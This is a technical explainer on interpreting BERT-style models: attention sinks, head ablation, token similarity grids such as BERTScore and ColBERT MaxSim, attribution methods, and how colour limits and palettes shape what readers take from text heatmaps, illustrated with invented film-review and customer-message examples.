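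A sink appears as a vertical band because almost every query token places a large share of its attention weight on the sink. If the axes are swapped, the band is horizontal.

One common test for attention sinks adds up each column and flags a token whose total exceeds the average by some factor, which one study in the survey set at 1,000. BERT could never have a sink by this standard. Each of the n rows sums to 1 and there are n columns, so the average column total is always 1 and no total can exceed n, which is at most 512 for BERT. A [SEP] token that received half the weight in every row of a 128-token text would have a total of 64.

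The survey treats the no-op account as one of several complementary explanations. Others describe how extreme values in the network produce the high scores, and how sinks serve as fixed reference points for other tokens' vectors. The best causal evidence for the softmax explanation comes from changing the softmax formula. For example, adding 1 to the denominator lets a row of attention weights sum to less than 1, and in one experiment this cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Su and colleagues note that researchers still don't know why the value vectors of sinks shrink, or how the pattern develops during training.

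Another explanation is that a sink acts as a constant bias, adding nearly the same vector at every position whatever the text. In *The Geometry of BERT*, Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione (2025) work out the extreme case, in which every row gives all its weight to one token and the head copies that token's value vector to every position. If the vector is close to zero, the head is nearly a no-op, and if it is long, the head sends the same signal everywhere. The map is identical in both cases, so interpreting a vertical band also requires measuring the value vectors or the head's output.

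Halevi and colleagues found that nearly all heads in the last layers of pre-trained BERT-base have similar maps, with columns on full stops and commas. They suggest that these columns could help divide a text into meaningful segments. But the columns would look the same if punctuation were simply a sink, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that punctuation generally contributes little.

The heads' outputs differed more than their attention maps did. Halevi and colleagues compared the output vectors of every pair of tokens within each head. In the last layer, most heads produced similar vectors mainly for tokens close together, but one did so for repeated tokens anywhere in the text.

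### Fine-tuning and switching heads off

Much of this evidence comes from BERT before fine-tuning. Kovaleva and colleagues compared each head's weights before and after fine-tuning and found that the last two layers changed most on six of the seven tasks. Findings about pre-trained heads are therefore most likely to hold after fine-tuning in the lower layers and least likely to hold in the last layer, which many heatmaps show. However, Htut and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two tasks and found no substantial change in the grammatical relations they could extract.

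The bands remain after fine-tuning. Kovaleva and colleagues found them almost exclusively on [CLS] and [SEP], although they had expected some to mark nouns, verbs or negation words. On one question-answering task, some heads gave more weight to words such as "not" than they had before fine-tuning, but the amounts were negligible compared with those for special tokens. For film reviews, the largest weight in the last layer's [CLS] row was on [SEP], as in the invented example.

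Researchers have to alter a classifier to find out which heads it needs. Kovaleva and colleagues switched off one head at a time by making it give every token in the text the same weight. On every task, switching off some heads improved the score, by up to 1.2 percentage points on MRPC. Switching off the whole first layer added 3.2 points on RTE, a task about deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

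Some of these gains may be chance, since they are the best of many trials and RTE has only 2,700 examples. But on MRPC and RTE, switching off a random head also helped on average, which can't be explained by picking the best result. A head "switched off" with equal weights still adds the average of all the value vectors, so a no-op head could contribute more than it did before.

A head's specialisation is a poor guide to its importance. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads in pre-trained BERT that link words to their roles in a situation, such as "he" to "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Switching off either head did not reduce accuracy on any task. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reached a similar result by pruning, which removes heads permanently. Heads with heterogeneous maps were hardly more likely than others to survive pruning (the correlation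 was .015).

The same numbered head may behave differently in a separately pre-trained copy of the model. Bondarenko and colleagues found that which heads had no-op patterns depended on the random starting values used in training, so a statement such as "head 10 in layer 8 finds direct objects" needs checking again for each copy.

The maps and the intervention were consistent in one case. The classifiers for RTE and for STS-B, which scores how similar two sentences are, relied on the same two heads, one in layer 2 and one in layer 4. Kovaleva and colleagues inspected those heads' maps for random inputs and found high weights on words that occurred in both sentences, so the models probably compared the sentences word by word.

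## Similarity heatmaps between a query text and a reference text

The two heads that matched repeated words were comparing one sentence with another. A heatmap can show such a comparison as a grid, with the tokens of one text on the rows and the tokens of the other on the columns. These grids are useful for paraphrase and inference classifiers, which label pairs of texts; for search engines, which score how well a document fits a query; and for systems that classify a text by comparing it with labelled examples. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes a simple, related method that marks a generated answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer reaches a threshold.

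Suppose that a company sorts customer messages by comparison. A customer writes "refund late", and one of the stored examples, labelled "payment complaint", reads "money back delayed". An invented model gives these similarities:

| Query token | money | back | delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | .71 | .68 | .55 |
| late | .52 | .50 | .74 |

### Cosine similarity and attention between texts

The numbers in this grid are cosine similarities. For two token vectors u and v, the cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

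cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of u and v is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Swapping u and v doesn't change it. The heatmap's rows have no fixed total, and here they add up to 1.94 and 1.76.

A grid of attention weights between two texts looks like a similarity heatmap, but its values have different properties. It requires a model that takes both texts as one sequence, such as BERT fine-tuned on the sentence pairs of MNLI. The grid is a block of the full attention matrix, with query tokens as rows and reference tokens as columns. As in any attention matrix, the weights are never negative, the weight from one token to another can differ from the weight in the other direction, and each full row sums to 1. The visible part of a row sums to less because each query token also attends to its own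 text and to the special tokens. If those took .80 of the weight in the row for "refund", the reference tokens "money", "back" and "delayed" would share the remaining .20.

A pale cell means different things in a similarity heatmap and an attention heatmap. Each cosine similarity depends only on the two vectors being compared, so a low value means only that they point in different directions. An attention weight also depends on the scores of other tokens, so it may be low only because another token, perhaps [SEP], had a much higher score.

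### From a grid to a score

A system that classifies or ranks texts needs one number for the whole grid. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to compute one for grading machine-written sentences against human-written references. Older measures such as BLEU count shared words and phrases, so if the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than the better paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars".

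BERTScore replaces exact matches with cosines. It matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, whether or not another token has already matched it. This is called greedy matching. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the tokens of the machine-written candidate and r₁, r₂ and so on are those of the reference, precision averages the highest cosine in each row and recall averages the highest in each column:

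P = (1/|c|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(cᵢ, rⱼ)

R = (1/|r|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(cᵢ, rⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

With the customer's message as the candidate, P = (.71 + .74) / 2 = .725. For recall, "money" and "back" both match "refund", and "delayed" matches "late", so R = (.71 + .68 + .74) / 3 = .71. The score F is about .717. A classifier would accept this match at a threshold of .70 but reject it at .75. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives rare tokens more weight.

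*ColBERT* (Khattab and Zaharia, 2020) used a similar calculation for search. A BERT ranker that takes the query and the document as one sequence must reprocess every document for each new query. ColBERT encodes the two texts separately, so a search engine can compute and store the document vectors in advance. ColBERT compares them with the query vectors only at the end, a design known as late interaction.

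The scoring rule, MaxSim, is a softer form of keyword search, as *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) explains. Suppose that the similarity of two tokens is 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The highest value in a row is then 1 if the query token occurs anywhere in the document, and adding up these values counts the query tokens that the document contains. "Refund late" would score 0 against "money back delayed". MaxSim uses cosines in place of the ones and zeros:

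MaxSim(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, dⱼ) = .71 + .74 = 1.45

This is BERTScore's precision formula without the division by the number of query tokens, so longer queries tend to get higher MaxSim scores. The total also depends on which text is the query. Reading the same grid by columns would give .71 + .68 + .74 = 2.13. In ColBERT itself, swapping the texts would also change the vectors, because the model marks each text with a special token, [Q] for a query or [D] for a document.

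### What the chosen cells explain

A MaxSim score is the sum of contributions from individual token pairs. In the example, the pair "refund" and "money" contributes .71, the pair "late" and "delayed" contributes .74, and the other four cells contribute nothing. If a heatmap colours all six cells by similarity, the .68 cell looks almost as dark as the .71 cell, even though it adds nothing to the score. Outlining the two contributing cells would show which pairs produce the score.

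A pair's contribution to the score can differ from its effect in a deletion test. The pair "refund" and "money" supplies almost half of the score. If the company deleted "money" from the stored example and the other vectors stayed the same, "refund" would match "back" at .68 instead, and the score would fall by only .03.

Each cell also compares two token vectors, which by the last layer contain information from the surrounding words. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, warn that a match between two token vectors is not a match between the input tokens at those positions. Splitting the similarity score into cells is exact for the final step of the calculation, but it does not show how each word influenced the vectors before that step.

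A classifier with further layers on top has no such sum. In a paraphrase classifier, for example, later steps transform the information that attention passes between the texts, so no set of attention cells adds up to the probability of "paraphrase". A cosine grid drawn from the same classifier's token vectors is even less directly related to the prediction, because the classifier never computes those cosines.

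Current tools make the exact split easy to obtain. Sentence Transformers, a Python library for comparing texts, added ColBERT-style models in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Multi-Vector (Late Interaction) Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers* (2026) shows the output of a script that lists the best match for each query token. The query was "when did richmond last play in a preliminary final", and the top result of 4,874 passages was about Richmond Football Club. These are five of the matches:

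| Query token | Best match in the passage | Cosine | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mond | mond | .986 | 8.0% |
| in | the | .973 | 7.9% |
| preliminary | preliminary | .939 | 7.6% |
| last | to | .925 | 7.5% |
| when | since | .915 | 7.4% |

"In" matches "the" with a higher cosine than "preliminary" matches itself, and "last" matches "to". The shares are nearly equal, so they are almost useless for identifying which words made this passage relevant. The third-ranked passage, about a European football final in 2018, scored 12.06, against 12.35 for the top-ranked passage. Comparing each query token's best cosine in two passages is a better way to see why one ranked above the other.

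Three special tokens supplied another 22.7% of the score. In the original ColBERT design, special tokens can have even more influence, because the model pads short queries with [MASK] tokens. *Visualizing ColBERT Queries*, an interactive demonstration, describes these as adding weight to the query's terms. ColBERTv2, a later version, pads every query to 32 tokens, so a 12-token query gets 20 [MASK] rows. A grid that shows only words would leave out most of the values summed to get the score.

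The library's built-in heatmap function is for documents stored as page images, with small patches of the page in place of reference tokens. By default, it adds up each patch's similarity to all the query tokens. Sentence Transformers' *Interpretability* notes that this total is not an attribution of the MaxSim score. In the refund grid, the column totals are 1.23 for "money", 1.18 for "back" and 1.29 for "delayed", so "back" would look nearly as important as the others although it contributed nothing to the score. The function can also draw a separate map for each query token, which is easier to relate to the score. The documentation recommends leaving out special tokens because they distort the heatmaps, but the remaining cells then no longer account for the full score.

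### Why BERT cosines bunch together

All the cosines in the Richmond example are above .9, even for words that have little to do with each other. This is partly because MaxSim picks the best of many candidates, and a long passage nearly always contains something fairly close. But BERT-style vectors also tend to have high cosines even for pairs that weren't chosen for their similarity.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in BERT and two other language models, ELMo and GPT-2. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. It was above 0 in almost every layer, which means the vectors occupy a narrow cone. The cone was generally narrower in higher layers. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine of almost 1. In BERT, the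 average was much higher in the second-to-last layer than in the last.

A cosine should therefore be compared with the average for random pairs of tokens. A cosine of .95 indicates a very close match if that average is 0, but if the average is .99, the two tokens are less alike than a typical random pair.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the effect to a few components of the vectors. A cosine is a sum with one term per component, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), so they could calculate how much each component added. One component can dominate the sum. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or .99. Without the first component, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

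In one study, 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia had an average cosine of .506 in BERT's second-to-last layer, and a single component out of 768 supplied 88% of that average. After the researchers removed that component, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so largely different pairs now looked most similar. A heatmap from that layer would have shown mostly the behaviour of the removed component.

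To test whether the models relied on the components that dominated the cosines, Timkey and van Schijndel set components to zero one at a time and measured how far the word predictions changed. Those components did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was milder in BERT than in GPT-2 or XLNet, another language model. The components' values depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the input, so they can make a grid reflect punctuation and position more than meaning.

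A simple correction is to standardise the vectors before computing the cosines. This means subtracting each component's average over a large collection of text and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no component dominates because of its scale. Standardising brought the cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in almost all layers of all the models, except BERT's early ones. Closer agreement with those ratings doesn't establish that a standardised grid is faithful to a particular classifier, and the models in the study had not been fine-tuned to compare texts.

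### Rescaling against a baseline

Zhang and colleagues had noticed the bunching in BERTScore and proposed a rescaling to make the numbers easier to read. They paired random sentences a million times for each language and model, and took the average score as the baseline b. A score x then becomes

(x − b) / (1 − b)

so that a typical random pair gets 0 and a perfect match still gets 1. Scores below the baseline become negative.

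The same formula works for the cells of a grid, but b should then be the average cosine of random token pairs. BERTScore averages the best matches, so its own baseline is higher than that of single cells. Suppose that random token pairs average .50 in the customer-message model, which is close to the figure for BERT's second-to-last layer. The rescaled grid is:

| Query token | money | back | delayed |
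|---|---|---|---|
| refund | .42 | .36 | .10 |
| late | .04 | .00 | .48 |

The unscaled grid would mislead a reader into thinking that every word of the message is at least moderately related to every word of the example. "Refund" scores .71 with "money" but also .55 with "delayed". After rescaling, .71 becomes .42 and .55 becomes .10, which is barely above the score for a random pair. The .50 for "late" and "back" becomes 0, because .50 is the unscaled score two unrelated tokens would get. The rescaled grid shows the intended matches, "refund" with "money back" and "late" with "delayed".

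The rescaled value depends on the baseline b. With a baseline of .30, the cosine of .55 would become .36 and look like a real relation again. Since the baseline varies with the model, the layer and the language, a heatmap of rescaled cosines should come with the baseline value and the method used to estimate it.

Rescaling subtracts the same number from every cell and divides by the same positive number, so it does not change how the cells rank and cannot correct a grid that one component dominates. Standardising the vectors can correct it, because doing so may change which pairs have the highest cosines.

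### Signed scores for token pairs

Many search and classification systems use sentence encoders, which turn each text into a single vector and compare only those two vectors, so they never compute a token grid. If an encoder averages its final token vectors, the dot product of the two averages equals the average of all the token-pair dot products. A grid built from those token-pair products can therefore still add up exactly to the score, but because it uses final-layer vectors, it leaves the same uncertainty about what each word contributed.

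Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, trace the score further back. (A Siamese encoder applies the same network to both texts.) Their method starts from a neutral input made of padding tokens, and shifts all sentence vectors so that this input has a similarity of 0 to everything. It then moves from the neutral input to the real text in small steps, measuring at each step how sensitive the sentence vector is to every component of the token vectors. The average of these measurements is a matrix J for each text. With a and b as the two inputs and rₐ and r_b as their neutral versions, the attribution to component i of one input and component j of the other is

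A(i, j) = (a − rₐ)ᵢ (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ (b − r_b)ⱼ

Summing the entries for each pair of tokens gives a token grid whose cells add up to the similarity score. A negative cell means that the pair lowered the similarity, not that it is evidence for a class such as negative sentiment. In one example, the method linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other.

One study examined 1,000 sentence pairs with an encoder based on MPNet, a relative of BERT. When the similarity score was attributed to the output vectors, 95% of the heatmap's cells were positive. When it was attributed to layer 11, one step earlier, 38% were negative. A heatmap made from the output vectors therefore hid most of the mismatches that lowered the score.

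The score also depended on many cells. The top 5% of pairs by size added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative cells can cancel or overshoot. The standard deviation fell below 5 points only when 78% of all pairs were included. A heatmap that shows only the few strongest pairs could therefore badly misrepresent an individual score.

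Getting an exact sum requires adjusting the encoder and fine-tuning it again, which lowered the best model's correlation with human similarity ratings by 1.7 points. Reaching the lower layers of that model also took a lot of computation, and the sums for the lowest ones had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps. Opitz and colleagues describe a later version that gives approximate attributions for unmodified encoders. They also caution that no existing method is guaranteed to be faithful. Even a correct total doesn't prove that each cell is right, because many different grids have the same sum.

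Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, tested another method, BiLRP, on a task where they knew which token pairs should matter. BiLRP takes each component of the sentence vector and passes its value back through the network, dividing it at every layer among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. It does this for both texts, then multiplies the two sets of results and sums the products over all components. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) had introduced the method for images.

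For the test, they fine-tuned BERT-base to predict how many nouns and proper nouns two sentences had in common. The correct grid highlights only pairs of identical nouns. BiLRP's grids had an average cosine similarity of .81 to the correct ones, compared with .67 for a plain grid of token-vector similarities and .62 for a method based on second derivatives. The plain grid highlighted identical words of every kind, including those irrelevant to the task. This is direct evidence that a similarity grid can look sensible without showing what a fine-tuned model does, although counting shared nouns is much simpler than judging meaning.

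They also tested ordinary sentence pairs. They started with an empty sentence, added the original tokens in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the sentence vector approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP's order worked best across the models and datasets. But ranking the tokens required summing each one's scores over all the tokens in the other sentence, so the test supports the ranking of single tokens more than the scores for individual token pairs.

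Across 1,379 sentence pairs, BiLRP also showed that matches between [SEP] tokens contributed most to similarity in a BERT without fine-tuning whose token vectors were averaged, ahead of matches between nouns. Leaving the special tokens out of the grid would have hidden this effect, which was much weaker in SBERT, an encoder fine-tuned for similarity. BiLRP is slow, taking about two minutes per sentence pair on an older graphics processor, because it needs a separate backward pass for each of the 768 components of both sentence vectors.

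Opitz and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that similarity models do not account enough for negation. If the customer had written "refund not late", "late" might still match "delayed" closely. MaxSim would also add the best cosine for "not", so the message could score higher as a payment complaint than "refund late" did.

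## Turning scores into colours

A similarity grid or a row of attention weights becomes a heatmap when plotting code assigns a colour to each number. The code needs a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and it usually computes where each score s falls between them:

x = (s − L) / (U − L)

A score equal to L has position 0 and gets the first colour in the palette, while a score equal to U has position 1 and gets the last. Scores outside this range get the colour at the nearer end, which is known as clipping. *Colormap Normalization*, in the documentation of the widely used Python plotting library Matplotlib, describes the same two steps. Matplotlib first normalises the scores to the range 0 to 1, linearly by default, and then looks up the colours.

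### Limits for the film review

Dropping the special tokens and renormalising gives the words in "the film was not good" scores of .095, .143, .119, .286 and .357, in order. The table shows where each score falls in the palette under different limits.

| Limits | the | film | was | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | .10 | .14 | .12 | .29 | .36 |
| 0 to the maximum | .27 | .40 | .33 | .80 | 1.00 |
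| Minimum to maximum | 0 | .18 | .09 | .73 | 1.00 |

The second row divides each score by the largest one, so "good" gets full colour even though its original weight was only .15. The third row stretches the scores over the whole palette, which also removes all colour from "the", as if it had received no attention.

Stretching can make nearly equal scores look very different. Suppose the five scores were .1960, .1978, .1969, .2033 and .2060. The largest is only 5% above the smallest, but stretching gives them exactly the same colours as the third row of the table. Dividing by the maximum would put all five between .95 and 1.00. The words would then correctly look equally important, but they would also all look very important, which can't be concluded from the scores.

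Taking the colour limits from the data can also cancel earlier processing, because the stretched colours stay the same if the code adds a constant to every score or multiplies every score by a positive number. In the customer-message grid, the cosines ran from .50 to .74, and rescaling against the baseline gave a range of 0 to .48. When either range is stretched to the full palette, the cell for "refund" and "money" is at position .875. The rescaling therefore changes the picture only if the limits are fixed, for example at 0 and 1. Seaborn, a Python library whose heatmap function draws such grids, infers the limits from the data by default.

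### Separate or shared limits

Setting colour limits separately for each row of a grid gives every row a fully coloured cell, but colours can no longer be compared between rows. If the code scales the two rows of the customer-message grid separately, the .55 for "refund" and "delayed" becomes 0 because it is the lowest value in its row. The .52 for "late" and "money" becomes .08, so the lower similarity gets the darker colour. Similarly, if each attention head has its own limits, a head that spreads its attention almost evenly can look as selective as one that concentrates on a single token.

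The same applies to whole texts. SHAP, a library that computes attribution scores, has a *text plot* example with film reviews scored by a DistilBERT classifier. Ignoring the sign, the largest passage score is 1.3 in the first review and 2.2 in the second. With separate limits, both passages would get the strongest colour, but on a shared linear scale from zero, the first would get about 60% of the full colour strength. When a user plots several texts together, SHAP gives them comparable colour ranges, and Inseq, a library for explaining text-generating models, also uses one maximum for all the texts shown. This doesn't help a reader compare figures from separate runs unless someone sets the same limits by hand.

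Attention weights aren't fully comparable between texts of different lengths, even when the heatmaps use the same colour limits. Ignoring special tokens, evenly spread attention would give each word a weight of .20 in a five-word review and .01 in a hundred-word review. A weight of .05 in the longer review is five times the even share, while the .357 for "good" in the shorter one is only about 1.8 times, yet "good" would be much darker on a shared scale. Multiplying each weight by the number of words before applying colour would show how far attention departs from an even spread.

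Using the same limits for a whole dataset makes colours comparable across texts but can leave most texts pale. DIANNA, another explanation library, uses fixed limits of −1 and 1 by default. With these limits, "good" would get 36% of the full colour, and the words of a long review would be almost white.

### Clipping and logarithmic scales

A single large value can have the same effect within one row. If the film review's heatmap includes [SEP], whose weight is .50, and the limits are 0 and .50, "not" has position .24 and "good" .30. Lowering the upper limit to .15 restores their stronger colours, but "good" then has the same colour as [SEP], which has more than three times its weight. The "robust" option in seaborn's heatmap function sets the limits from quantiles instead of the extreme values, so it can clip such outliers without the user choosing a limit.

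A logarithmic scale keeps every value distinct. Equal ratios between scores become equal steps in colour, so the step from .05 to .10 is as large as the step from .10 to .20. With limits of .04 and .50, "not" is at position .43, "good" at .52 and [SEP] at 1.00. "Good" therefore gets more than half as much colour as [SEP] with less than a third of its weight, and readers who assume a linear scale will overestimate it. The method also can't handle zeros or negative scores, which have no logarithm.

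Some evidence suggests that limits affect what people conclude. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether highlighted regions matched an object in a photograph. The regions came from Grad-CAM, a method that scores the areas of an image by their importance to a classifier. Each person saw nine versions of the same scores with different display settings and selected those that captured the object. For the 30 people who saw heatmaps, the lower limit had the strongest influence. Raising it hides weakly scored areas, and people preferred it higher when the scores spread beyond the object. Widening the range around the same midpoint made little difference.

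The size of the effect may differ in text, which lacks the continuous regions of a photograph, but the mechanism carries over easily. Raising the lower limit to .20 in the film review would leave only "not" and "good" coloured, as a person might have marked them. This would make the heatmap more plausible without changing the scores or their faithfulness.

### Sequential, diverging and rainbow palettes

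A sequential palette runs from light to dark, or the reverse, and suits scores that run from low to high. A diverging palette has two hues that meet at a neutral colour, and suits scores with a meaningful midpoint. *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations* (Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the standard advice. Attention weights have a natural minimum of 0 but no natural midpoint, so a sequential palette suits them.

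A diverging palette can make small positive weights look negative. Suppose the code stretches the film review's scores over a blue-white-red palette. White falls at .226, halfway between the lowest and highest scores. "The" is then fully blue, "was" 82% blue and "film" 64% blue, while "not" is 45% red and "good" fully red. Readers would reasonably conclude that the three blue words counted against the prediction, but attention weights can't show that.

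This mistake is easy to make with ready-made code. *Visualize attention over text with background colors*, a script that the user ihsgnef shared on GitHub, takes a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and uses a palette that runs from red through white, at .5, to blue. All five scores in the film review are below .5, so every word would be red. "The", which has the least attention, would have the strongest colour because its score is furthest from .5.

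For scores that can be negative, the limits should be equally far from zero. In Matplotlib's example, limits of −1 and +1 place zero at the white centre of a red-blue palette. Some tools do this automatically. By default, Treescope's *text_on_color*, a function for colouring text, sets the lower limit to minus the upper one and uses a diverging palette. If the user specifies a lower limit, it switches to a sequential palette, so setting that limit to 0 is enough to get a suitable palette for attention weights.

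Rainbow palettes have a different weakness. Their colours look orderly in a legend, but Schloss and colleagues note that readers find the order hard to see when the colours are scrambled in the display. This matters especially for text, because neighbouring words often have unrelated scores. Both ends of Jet, a well-known rainbow palette, are also dark, so the lowest and highest scores can look similarly prominent. Rainbow palettes do have defenders, and some studies found that people identify specific values better when the hue varies. A palette that changes hue while getting steadily darker offers some of that benefit and keeps the order visible.

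### Darker or brighter for more

On a white page, a word with a score of zero usually has no background colour, so higher scores have to be darker. In grids, higher scores are often brighter. Zhao and colleagues used a palette that runs from dark through red to bright yellow, modelled on the glow of a heated object. *A Visual Interpretation-Based Self-Improved Classification System Using Virtual Adversarial Training* (Jiang, Kamei and colleagues, 2023), which presents a BERT classifier for spam tweets, uses both conventions. Brighter cells in its attention grids mean more attention, while deeper colours in its coloured text mean a larger contribution.

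Readers generally expect darker colours to mean larger values. To test this, Schloss and colleagues showed 30 people 8-by-8 grids of invented animal sightings on another planet and asked whether there were more sightings early or late in the day. The legend assigned "greater" to the dark end of the scale in half of the trials and to the light end in the other half. People were right 97% of the time, and across four palettes they answered faster overall when dark meant more.

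The background mattered for some palettes. With a grey scale on black, using darker colours for larger values no longer had an advantage. Schloss and colleagues propose that a palette whose colours fade into the background seems to vary in opacity, and that people expect more opaque areas to mean more. On a white page, the darkest colour is also the most opaque, so this fits the expectation that darker means more, but on a black page the two expectations conflict. A second experiment with palettes designed to fade into the background supported this explanation. *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics* (2023) notes that the opacity expectation can override the darkness one, as can strong associations, such as light yellow with sunshine.

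In *Understanding the opaque-is-more bias and saturated-is-more bias*, Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss (2026) found that people expect more opaque colours to mean more, even when lightness varies little, and that they expect the same of more saturated colours. Text heatmaps usually use one hue that fades into the page, so opacity and saturation probably both influence how people read them. In a browser's dark mode, a fixed white-to-blue palette would put the brightest boxes behind the words with the lowest scores. A blue whose opacity rises with the score would fade to black behind those words instead, which is closer to what readers expect.

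When people have a legend and can give the task their full attention, a colour scale that runs in the wrong direction mostly slows them down, but it may do more harm when they are also doing something else. In *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal-sightings task with 167 people, about half of whom also had to monitor phone messages. Answers took 2 seconds on average and were about 0.17 seconds faster when dark meant more. When light meant more, errors increased significantly only among those who were multitasking. In a second experiment, with 117 people and a limit of 1.75 seconds per grid, people made more errors overall when light meant more. The multitaskers missed the deadline least often when dark meant more and "greater" was at the top of the legend.

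These experiments used grids with legends, but many text heatmaps have no legend. Their readers can rely only on their expectations, so the direction of the colour scale probably matters more.

Readers tend to expect darker colours to mean more of the quantity they care about, which is not always the number in the data. Soto, Schoenlein and Schloss (2023) studied cases where the two conflict, such as a ranking in which number 1 is the healthiest. People tended to expect dark to mean more of the concept, such as healthiness, unless the concept was not very salient. For this reason, they warn designers against relying on software defaults. If a heatmap shows each word's rank by attention, rank 1 should be darkest even though it is the smallest number.

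### Opacity and legible words

In a text heatmap, unlike a grid, people have to read the words through the colour. The documentation for *attention viz*, a small tool for colouring text, warns that very dark backgrounds make words hard to read when attention is highly concentrated. The tool has an opacity setting to lighten the backgrounds.

The opacity setting can make the colour bar wrong, because DIANNA applies it to the words but not to the bar. A comment in the source code lists this as work still to do. On a white page, a word with a score of 1 and an opacity of 0.5 appears pink instead of red. The colour bar shows the same pink at 0.5, so a reader would take the word's score to be 0.5. The default opacity is 1, which avoids the problem.

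DIANNA also leaves unscored words uncoloured and gives words with a score of zero a white background. These look identical on a white page, so readers can't tell whether the method scored a word as irrelevant or didn't score it at all. A grey outline or grey lettering for unscored words would show the difference.

### Colour-vision accessibility

Some readers can't distinguish the colours in a palette that varies only in hue. The best-known example is red and green of similar lightness, and Jiang and colleagues use those two colours for words that support or oppose the predicted label. Steady changes in lightness make a sequential palette easier to read, and they remain visible in black-and-white print. They can't fully solve the problem for a diverging palette, because its two ends may be equally dark, so a reader who can't tell the hues apart also needs a printed sign or number. Heatmap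 functions such as seaborn's can print the value in each cell.

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared Cividis, a palette designed for people with colour-vision deficiency, with Coolwarm and a blue-white-red palette in an online study of 455 people. Each participant saw 16 photographs with heatmaps that one of three methods had produced for an image classifier. They judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct and rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could use the heatmap.

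Mean accuracy was 51.4%, close to guessing, but mean confidence was 73%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between palettes, or between the 377 people who reported no visual impairment and the 78 who did, 55 of whom reported colour blindness. However, the impaired group reported lower confidence, more effort and lower efficiency. The table shows these gaps as rank-biserial correlations, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every unimpaired participant had a better rating than every impaired participant.

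| Palette | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white-red | .30 | .34 | .25 |
| Cividis | .46 | .47 | .52 |
| Coolwarm | .52 | .57 | .69 |

Cividis did not close any of the gaps. Labarta and colleagues also report that some gaps were wider with Cividis than with the blue-white-red palette, but the evidence for this is weaker, and the difference could be chance. The p-values for Cividis are less extreme than its larger correlations would produce with 455 people, which implies that they were calculated from far fewer observations. The impaired group also combined colour blindness with low vision and other conditions, and a palette designed for colour blindness may not help with the others.

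The accuracy result is of little use for judging palettes in general. When nearly everyone is guessing, accuracy can't show whether one palette is better than another, and the heatmaps may have lacked the information needed for the task. The accuracy figure also can't be applied to text, because judging an image classifier from a photograph is a different task from reading a coloured review. Two more modest lessons do apply to text. Confidence is not evidence that people have understood a heatmap, and designers need to test a supposedly accessible palette with the people it is meant for.

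### What a figure should state

Readers can correct for many of these effects if they know the settings. A legend should show the numbers at both ends, because the labels "low" and "high" fit a nearly uniform row as well as a concentrated one. The caption should identify whether the colour limits come from a row, a grid, a text or a dataset, and whether the code clipped any scores or used a logarithmic scale. It should also describe any earlier normalisation and list the omitted tokens, preferably with their share of the weight.

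For the film review, a caption could read: "Last-layer attention from [CLS]. Special tokens omitted (58% of the weight) and remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1. Linear scale from white (0) to dark blue (.357, the maximum in this text)." A reader could then calculate that the dark blue behind "good" stands for an original weight of .15.

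## Positive and negative colours

Even with a complete caption, the dark blue behind "good" can't show whether the word supported the label or opposed it, because attention weights are never negative. A deletion test can show this. Suppose that the classifier gives these probabilities:

| Text | P(negative) | Fall from .90 |
|---|---|---|
| the film was not good | .90 | |
| the film was good ("not" removed) | .10 | .80 |
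| the film was not ("good" removed) | .93 | −.03 |

A word's polarity is whether it pushes the model toward or away from a label. Removing "not" lowers the probability of "negative" by .80, so "not" supports that label. Removing "good" raises the probability by .03, so "good" slightly opposes the label, even though it has the most attention of the five words. The heatmap shows both words in the same hue, with "good" darker than "not".

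### What attention leaves out

The missing sign is easiest to find in a very small model. In the classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, a single attention layer feeds straight into a linear output step. With one head, the score for a class is

y = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ

Here α is the attention weight from [CLS] to a token, and s is the score that the output step would give to that token's value vector alone. Suppose s for the negative class is 3 for "not" and −1 for "good". With the weights from the film review, "not" adds .12 × 3 = .36 to the score, and "good" adds .15 × −1 = −.15. An attention heatmap shows only α, so it doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the score.

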